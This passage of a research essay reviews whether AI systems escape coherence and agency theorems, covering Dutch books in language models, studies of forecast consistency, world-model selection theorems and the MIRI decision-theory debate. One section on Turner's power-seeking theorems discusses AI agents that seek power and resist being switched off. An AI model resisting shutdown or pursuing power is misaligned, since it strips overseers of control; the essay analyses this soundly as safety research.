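Suppose the program always outputs the most likely reply. Asked about A, it answers 30 per cent, and asked about B, 40 per cent. Asked about "A or B", it answers 30 per cent, because the last two rows both give that figure and have a combined probability of 0.6. If it bets at these probabilities, it pays $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A happens and $40 for a similar ticket on B. It also sells, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if either happens. Any winnings on the first two tickets go to the buyer of the third, so the program loses $40 whatever happens. A person who was unsure which row was right would average them and answer 21, 25 and 46 per cent, which is coherent.

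Preferences can fail in the same way. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A over B over C, and 0.2 to each of B over C over A, C over A over B, and C over B over A. The probability is then 0.6 for each of A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the model always gives the more probable answer, its choices form a cycle that a trader can use as a money pump. Sampling makes this worse, because even a model with only two rankings will sometimes use different rankings for different comparisons.

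Goldstein assumes that the model spreads its probability over replies as a person might spread belief over hypotheses. A network could instead put nearly all its probability on the replies 21, 25 and 46. Goldstein answers that training to predict text rewards a model for remaining uncertain between replies. This is plausible for a model that has only learned to predict text. But "never" is too strong, because later training can change which replies are likely, and a model that reasons first can work out the average before it answers. Buchanan and Foster asked each of their questions in a separate session, as Goldstein's argument requires, and found few cycles after removing the effect of position.

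Goldstein also explains how a model can avoid giving incoherent probabilities. If all the questions come in one conversation, the prompt includes the model's earlier answers. A model that has already given 30 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, where A and B are mutually exclusive, can use those answers to calculate 70 per cent for "A or B". It may still answer incorrectly, but it no longer lacks the earlier answers. Goldstein suggests that any agent here may belong to the conversation rather than to the underlying model.

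This resembles the rule that protects an agent with incomplete preferences, which works only if the agent remembers what it has turned down. A bookmaker who opens a new conversation for each bet removes that memory. A company that runs thousands of separate conversations with one model is therefore easier to exploit than one would expect from a single conversation, unless it keeps a shared record of the model's commitments.

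### Training models towards coherence

Several studies that Andrews reviews suggest that training can at least reduce incoherence in language models, so incoherence may not be an inherent part of being a neural network. Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models misapply Bayes' rule, which determines how far new evidence should change a probability. For example, if 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 per cent of cases but also gives a positive result for 9 per cent of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 9 per cent chance of being ill. When they trained language models to imitate the predictions of a program that applies the rule correctly, the models improved greatly, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

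Andrews proposes a more general method that does not need correct answers to imitate. The trainer asks the agent for the probabilities of several logically related events, then calculates the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar at stake. This profit is 10 cents for an agent that gives 60 per cent to rain and 60 per cent to no rain, and zero for any agent whose probabilities are coherent. Training would then push the profit towards zero while also serving the developer's other goals. Andrews describes similar penalties for choices between goods and for investments under uncertainty.

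The first penalty is based on de Finetti's theorem, which guarantees that if the penalty is zero, some consistent set of probabilities fits all the answers. No further test of the same answers could then find an inconsistency. But consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate, since a model that gives rain a probability of zero every day also has a penalty of zero. Andrews therefore presents the method as an addition to other training. Andrews also recommends testing for consistency within one role at a time, because a model playing an optimist and a pessimist need not give the same forecasts in both roles.

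Buchanan and Foster had some success with narrower training, in which they trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen attitudes to risk, with *β* at 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new portfolios, the trained models had *β* values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both treated identical portfolios almost equally, scoring about 0.99, compared with 0.836 before training. The score for ignoring a clearly worse third option rose from 0.92 to 0.95 in one model but fell to 0.80 in the other, so training towards a coherent utility function did not remove every kind of incoherence.

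Coherence also seems to go with accuracy. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues (2025) found substantial inconsistencies in the forecasts of language models, even those that reason at length, and that the more consistent forecasters were more accurate. When Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded models only for accurate forecasts, the forecasts also became more consistent. This matters for the exemption claim because incoherent forecasts contain errors even when no bookmaker is there to exploit them. If a model's probabilities for two exclusive events do not add up to its probability that either one happens, at least one of the three is wrong.

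### Random and systematic errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reported that larger models often do not behave less erratically than smaller ones, although they should if coherence comes with capability. The researchers asked a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into *bias*, the error of its average answer, and *variance*, the scatter around that average. They called variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". This is different from breaking the axioms of probability or utility, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0 even if its preferences are cyclic.

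Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. This was partly because the models reason longer about harder questions. But even on the same question, errors were more random in longer attempts than in shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate.

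The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their errors became less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a problem with the evidence on size. For multiple-choice questions, the formula behind the main results treats a model's most common answer as almost its entire average answer. Whenever the most common answer is right, the bias is therefore close to zero, and all the remaining error counts as variance. Here is what happens with 30 answers to a question when only the right answer and one wrong answer occur:

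| Right answers | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 3% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 100% |
| 29 | 1 | 100% |

The last model is the most reliable of the four and as consistent as the first, yet it gets the highest possible score. Larger models give more right answers to hard questions, so this effect alone could produce the reported trend. Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with other formulas, but this does not remove the problem, because with squared errors the four scores would be 3, 33, 67 and 97 per cent, equal to each model's share of right answers.

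The finding about long reasoning is better supported, because it also appears when comparing attempts of similar accuracy and in programming tasks with a different measure. It somewhat supports the view that models do not pursue one goal consistently through a long task. But it does not exempt them from any theorem, since random and systematic errors both leave a task undone.

### Capability or format

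The coherence researchers have found has two possible explanations. One is that models become more coherent as they become more capable. Evidence for this includes Mazeika and colleagues' results for larger models, the benefits of reasoning, and the decrease in inconsistency when models learn to forecast accurately. Andrews also cites a 2023 study by Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues in which later models departed less from rational choice than earlier ones.

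The other explanation is that a test in one format mostly measures how a model handles that format. A much weaker model's results support this. In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a series of budgets to divide between two goods at different prices. Such choices can contradict each other. Suppose a shopper with $10 buys 2 apples and 4 pears when apples cost $1 and pears $2, but 4 apples and 2 pears when the prices are swapped. Each time, the shopper could have bought the other basket for $8, so the two choices imply opposite preferences. The standard score for these choices is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears only if each budget is counted as 80 per cent or less of its actual value.

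In tests of how consistent its choices were, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average, higher than people in comparable experiments. Andrews notes that these tests used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so they may have been too easy to reveal much inconsistency. In a 2025 study by Wen, giving models a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made their choices substantially less consistent.

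Studies of models that answer without reasoning also have conflicting results. Tak and colleagues found that such models often fail basic requirements of rationality, while Buchanan and Foster found almost perfect transitivity. Buchanan and Foster used portfolios described by two numbers and corrected for the order of the options, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

The two explanations are compatible. More capable models do seem to be more coherent when a problem has a clear structure, but this doesn't show that one set of preferences lies behind everything a model does. To test that, a researcher has to measure preferences in one format and use them to predict behaviour in another. Zhou and Ackerman did this and found no effect on writing quality. They also describe an earlier 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their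 advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A fitted utility function may therefore help predict what a model will recommend or refuse, but be of little use in predicting how hard it will work for the outcomes it ranks highest.

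## What competence requires of an agent of any design

Some theorems start from what a system can do, rather than from its preferences or beliefs as coherence tests do, and derive what else must be true of it. These theorems are a hard test for the claim that neural and probabilistic systems escape the formal limits, because they apply even to systems without written rules or consistent preferences.

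### The world-model theorem

A *world model* describes what each action is likely to lead to. Engineers can give an agent a world model to plan with, or train it to act well without giving it one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal world model, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to reach enough multi-step goals has a world model anyway, in the sense that an observer can calculate one from its choices.

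The theorem assumes the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent never chooses at random.
- The agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time and *δ* is 0.2, this agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

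Let *p* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. If the agent meets the standard for all goals of depth up to *n*, the estimate of *p* calculated from its choices is wrong by at most:

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If *p* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and about 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. At the greater depth, the error is at most about 0.02 even for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (a *δ* of 0.9).

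### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes and then shuts again. A researcher who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most *k* times. Or it can press a green button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than *k* times. The robot cannot influence whether a push opens the door, so it can only bet on the more likely outcome, and the first button it presses shows which outcome it bet on.

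| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Green |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Green |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Green |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Red |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Red |

The researcher raises *k* from 0 and sees a perfect robot switch to red at 3. Only a probability between about 26 and 35 per cent would make it switch there. With 1,000 pushes, it would switch at 300, which narrows the range to about a tenth of a percentage point.

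A less competent robot has a less precise switching point. If *δ* is 0.4, the robot can press red when *k* is 2, because 38.3 is 62 per cent of 61.7. It cannot press green when *k* is 3, because 35.0 is only 54 per cent of 65.0. It therefore switches when *k* is 2 or 3, and the researcher estimates the probability at 20 or 30 per cent.

Conversely, the theorem limits how well any agent, whether a neural network or a hand-written planner, can perform if it is wrong about its environment. Suppose an agent's choices imply that the door opens on 20 per cent of pushes when the true figure is 30. Then for at least one goal of depth up to 1,001, its chance of success is at most about 4 per cent of the best possible.

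The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the agent uses the information to plan. An agent that looked up every choice in an enormous table would also satisfy the theorem. Still, the result is more informative than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. Under that theorem, an agent's rule for choosing actions counts as a model even if the rule is to do the same thing in every state.

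Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Agents that escape the theorem

A short-sighted agent needs no world model. If a robot cares only about whether a door is open a moment from now, it has to know whether pushing or kicking is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. It will push whether the chances of success are 30 per cent for pushing and 20 for kicking, or 90 and 80. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect only at such one-step goals, its choices put no useful bound on any of the probabilities.

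Choosing at random offers a smaller escape. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that make random choices, provided *δ* is below one half. The proof needs this condition because a robot that tosses a coin to pick a button always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing about the door. If a robot does reliably better than the coin, its choices must reveal the probability, though the estimate is less precise than for a robot that never chooses at random.

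The assumption that the agent sees everything is more serious, since real agents rarely do. Cifuentes proves a version without it, but notes that the result is odd because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent may be unable to see these states, so it can achieve a goal without finding out. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent would not need to know any of the probabilities.

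Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers what an agent must remember when some states are hidden. Suppose a door looks the same every day but opens 90 per cent of the time if an alarm rang that morning and 10 per cent of the time if it didn't. An agent that remembers whether the alarm rang can predict whether the door will open with 90 per cent accuracy. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it must make the same bet in both, and when they are equally common it will be right only half the time. Good performance therefore requires a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

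Nayebi also requires only good average performance over a set of test goals, rather than competence at every goal. This is closer to how developers evaluate real systems, but it makes the conclusion depend on the tests. An agent has to keep track of the differences that its tasks depend on, but it need not represent anything else, such as the alarm if no task involves it.

Demanding competence at every goal is unrealistic as well as strict. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents whose choices depend only on the present state and the goal. It proves that any such agent that is not perfect falls below any fixed standard once the goals are deep enough. Small shortfalls can multiply. For example, an agent that does 1 per cent worse than possible at a stage it must repeat 500 times has less than 1 per cent of the best possible chance of success.

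Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. If an agent meets a *δ* of 0.05 on such goals up to a depth of 100, and the true probability is 0.3, the probability implied by its choices is within about 0.017 of the true value, though the agent may be badly wrong about everything else. The procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check what an agent knows about parts of the world that people have already measured.

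### Adapting when causes change

An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns the ability to keep making good decisions after the environment changes. Suppose a program guesses which patients have flu from whether they have a fever. Past records show that the two go together, but not which causes the other. A new drug that lowers everyone's temperature would reduce the number of flu cases if fever caused flu, but not if flu causes fever. A program that still guesses well after this change, and after many others like it, has to distinguish the two possibilities.

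Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, anyone who knew a perfect agent's decision rule for every change of a certain kind to the environment could work out the causes and their strengths. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the result is slightly inaccurate and may omit weak causes. The theorem assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment, which is true of diagnosing flu but not of treating it. The proof also requires a decision rule for each change, as if someone had told the agent what changed.

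Adapting to a new environment therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent in an unchanging hospital can plan perfectly without knowing whether flu causes fever or fever causes flu, as long as it knows how often the two occur together after each action.

### Redirectable agents and power

The theorems so far are about what a competent agent must know, but there is also one about what it will tend to do. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many simple environments, most goals are easiest to achieve by staying alive and keeping options open. They called this seeking power, where power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their theorem applied only to agents that choose optimally, so anyone who thinks neural networks are too messy to be optimal could object that the theorem doesn't apply to those networks.

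*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed that assumption. Its first example comes from Pac-Man. A ghost kills the player if he goes left, but he can get either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so an agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility goes right in those four.

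The same counting works for agents that do not maximise anything. For example, a program with a dial numbered from 1 to 6 that goes left, and so dies, only when the dial is at 1 survives at five of the six settings. The program must be *retargetable*, meaning that changing some parameter can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose each setting that leads to death can be rearranged in *n* ways into settings that lead to survival, and no two of them produce the same rearrangement. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. A program that goes left whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

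Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods make agents more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects items from many rooms. An early deep-learning method, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could redirect it to the others. A method that explores further can be redirected. If its agent stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, swapping the two values makes the agent leave to get the sword. Leaving the room allows many more outcomes than staying, so a method that can reach them all will train agents to leave under most rewards.

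An agent therefore cannot escape this theorem just by being irrational, but a trained network may escape it in other ways. The theorem gives equal weight to all rearrangements of the parameters, but developers do not choose among them at random. Even if 999 rewards in 1,000 would produce an agent that resists being switched off, developers might still find and use the remaining one. Their chance of doing so depends on how well they can predict the results of training, which the theorem does not cover.

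It also matters which parameter redirects the agent. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewards change a network during training but don't necessarily become its goal. They only speculate that different rewards would give advanced agents different internal goals. For a language model, the obvious parameter is the prompt. Changing the prompt can redirect a model from writing a poem to booking a flight, but this doesn't make the model retargetable towards resisting its operators. If training has made it accept being switched off whatever its task, it resembles in this respect the Pac-Man program that always goes left. The promised rewards in Zhou and Ackerman's writing contest were also a parameter, and changing them did not noticeably redirect the models' effort.

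Turner and Tadepalli list further exceptions. An agent may be retargetable only between immediate actions, such as moving left or right, and not between final outcomes. They consider such an agent less worrying but also less useful. They also did not see how to apply their main theorem to partly hidden environments with infinitely many states, and a language-model agent working on the internet is arguably in such an environment.

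### What idealised agents are for

A more general disagreement remains about whether the mathematics of ideal agents helps anyone understand the AI systems people build. It peaked in the late 2010s over the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on subjects such as decision theory and logical induction.

One argument for such work compares an ideal reasoner to a Carnot engine. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that an engine running between two temperatures can turn only a limited share of its heat into work. If the hot side is at 600 kelvin and the cold side at 300, the limit is 1 − 300/600, or half. Only an ideal engine that runs infinitely slowly reaches this limit. Nobody tries to build one, but the limit applies to every real engine. On this view, researchers could similarly learn something about every reasoner, however messy, from a theory of ideal reasoning.

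Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave a related defence of its research on decision theory. One leading theory judges an action by what it causes and the other by what it is evidence for, and both recommend strange and inconsistent behaviour in some cases. Bensinger took this as a sign that people misunderstand something basic about decision-making, and expected that clearing it up would help explain how systems pursue goals in general. Critics often assumed that MIRI wanted engineers to program the right decision theory into an AI, or feared that they would program in a wrong one, but Bensinger said this had never been the main reason for the research. Bensinger added that it would be fine for an AI to acquire good reasoning without anyone building it in, as long as the system was safe and reliable and its safety-relevant properties were not hidden.

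Daniel Dewey, who ran the grants programme for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that no one seemed to have used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that one such description, an uncomputable ideal agent called AIXI, inspired their work, but he considered this much weaker support than MIRI's case needed. He estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that MIRI's approach, if it matured, would significantly help people build safe AI, and about 10 per cent after allowing for other safety research.

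The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar argument about timing. Shah was unsure that an ideal reasoner comparable to a Carnot engine exists, and argued that even if it does, people would have to discover it, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning before powerful AI arrived by other means. Shah accepted that more advanced agents would be harder to exploit with money pumps and more likely to fit some utility function, as the coherence theorems suggest. But that function need not be simple, and the agent need not calculate with it. Shah also claimed that logical induction and MIRI's decision theory did little to explain AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Another participant replied that probability theory and game theory had done a great deal to explain how people built such programs, so the question was whether the newer theory could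 become as useful.

The Carnot comparison fits some theorems better than others. The world-model theorem resembles Carnot's result because it limits any agent's performance according to how accurate a picture of the environment its choices reflect. Expected-utility maximisation is a weaker match, since an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid every certain loss without maximising expected utility. The history of engines also gives Shah some support, since steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century when Carnot published his result.

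Both critics said what would change their minds. Shah would count the claim about powerful AI as false if MIRI's kind of theory succeeded and significantly influenced the first powerful systems. Dewey wanted to see someone use a complete mathematical description to solve a problem in an existing system. He would also have become more hopeful about the theory if the main alternative, training AI to reason as people do, ran into serious difficulties. Bensinger named no test, but the conditions about safety imply that the theory would be much less needed if developers built powerful systems without it, could see how those systems reasoned about what matters, and found them reliable.

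The systems built since then support Shah's view of how powerful AI would arrive. Developers train language models with methods that do not come from logical induction or MIRI's decision theory, yet some of these models can find proofs of famous conjectures. Good reasoning can evidently arise without anyone building it in, a possibility Bensinger had allowed for.

Bensinger's other conditions are harder to meet. In the medical tests by Yamin and colleagues, the probabilities models gave were not the beliefs behind their decisions. So asking a model what it believes is not yet a reliable way to predict how it will act, and a better theory of what to look for could still be useful.

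The evidence Dewey asked for exists only in part. Researchers have used the axioms of expected utility to find inconsistencies in language models, but those axioms belong to the older decision theory, whose usefulness was not in dispute. The world-model theorems are nearer to what MIRI hoped for. Nayebi calls them "selection theorems", a term from John Wentworth's work on the theory of agents, because they show what structure good performance selects for. They start from a general definition of competence, and the method of Richens and colleagues has extracted correct information from trained agents without examining their inner workings. But those agents operated in an environment with only 20 states. To apply the method to a language model that books flights or runs a laboratory, a researcher would first need a list of the possible states of its environment, which nobody has.
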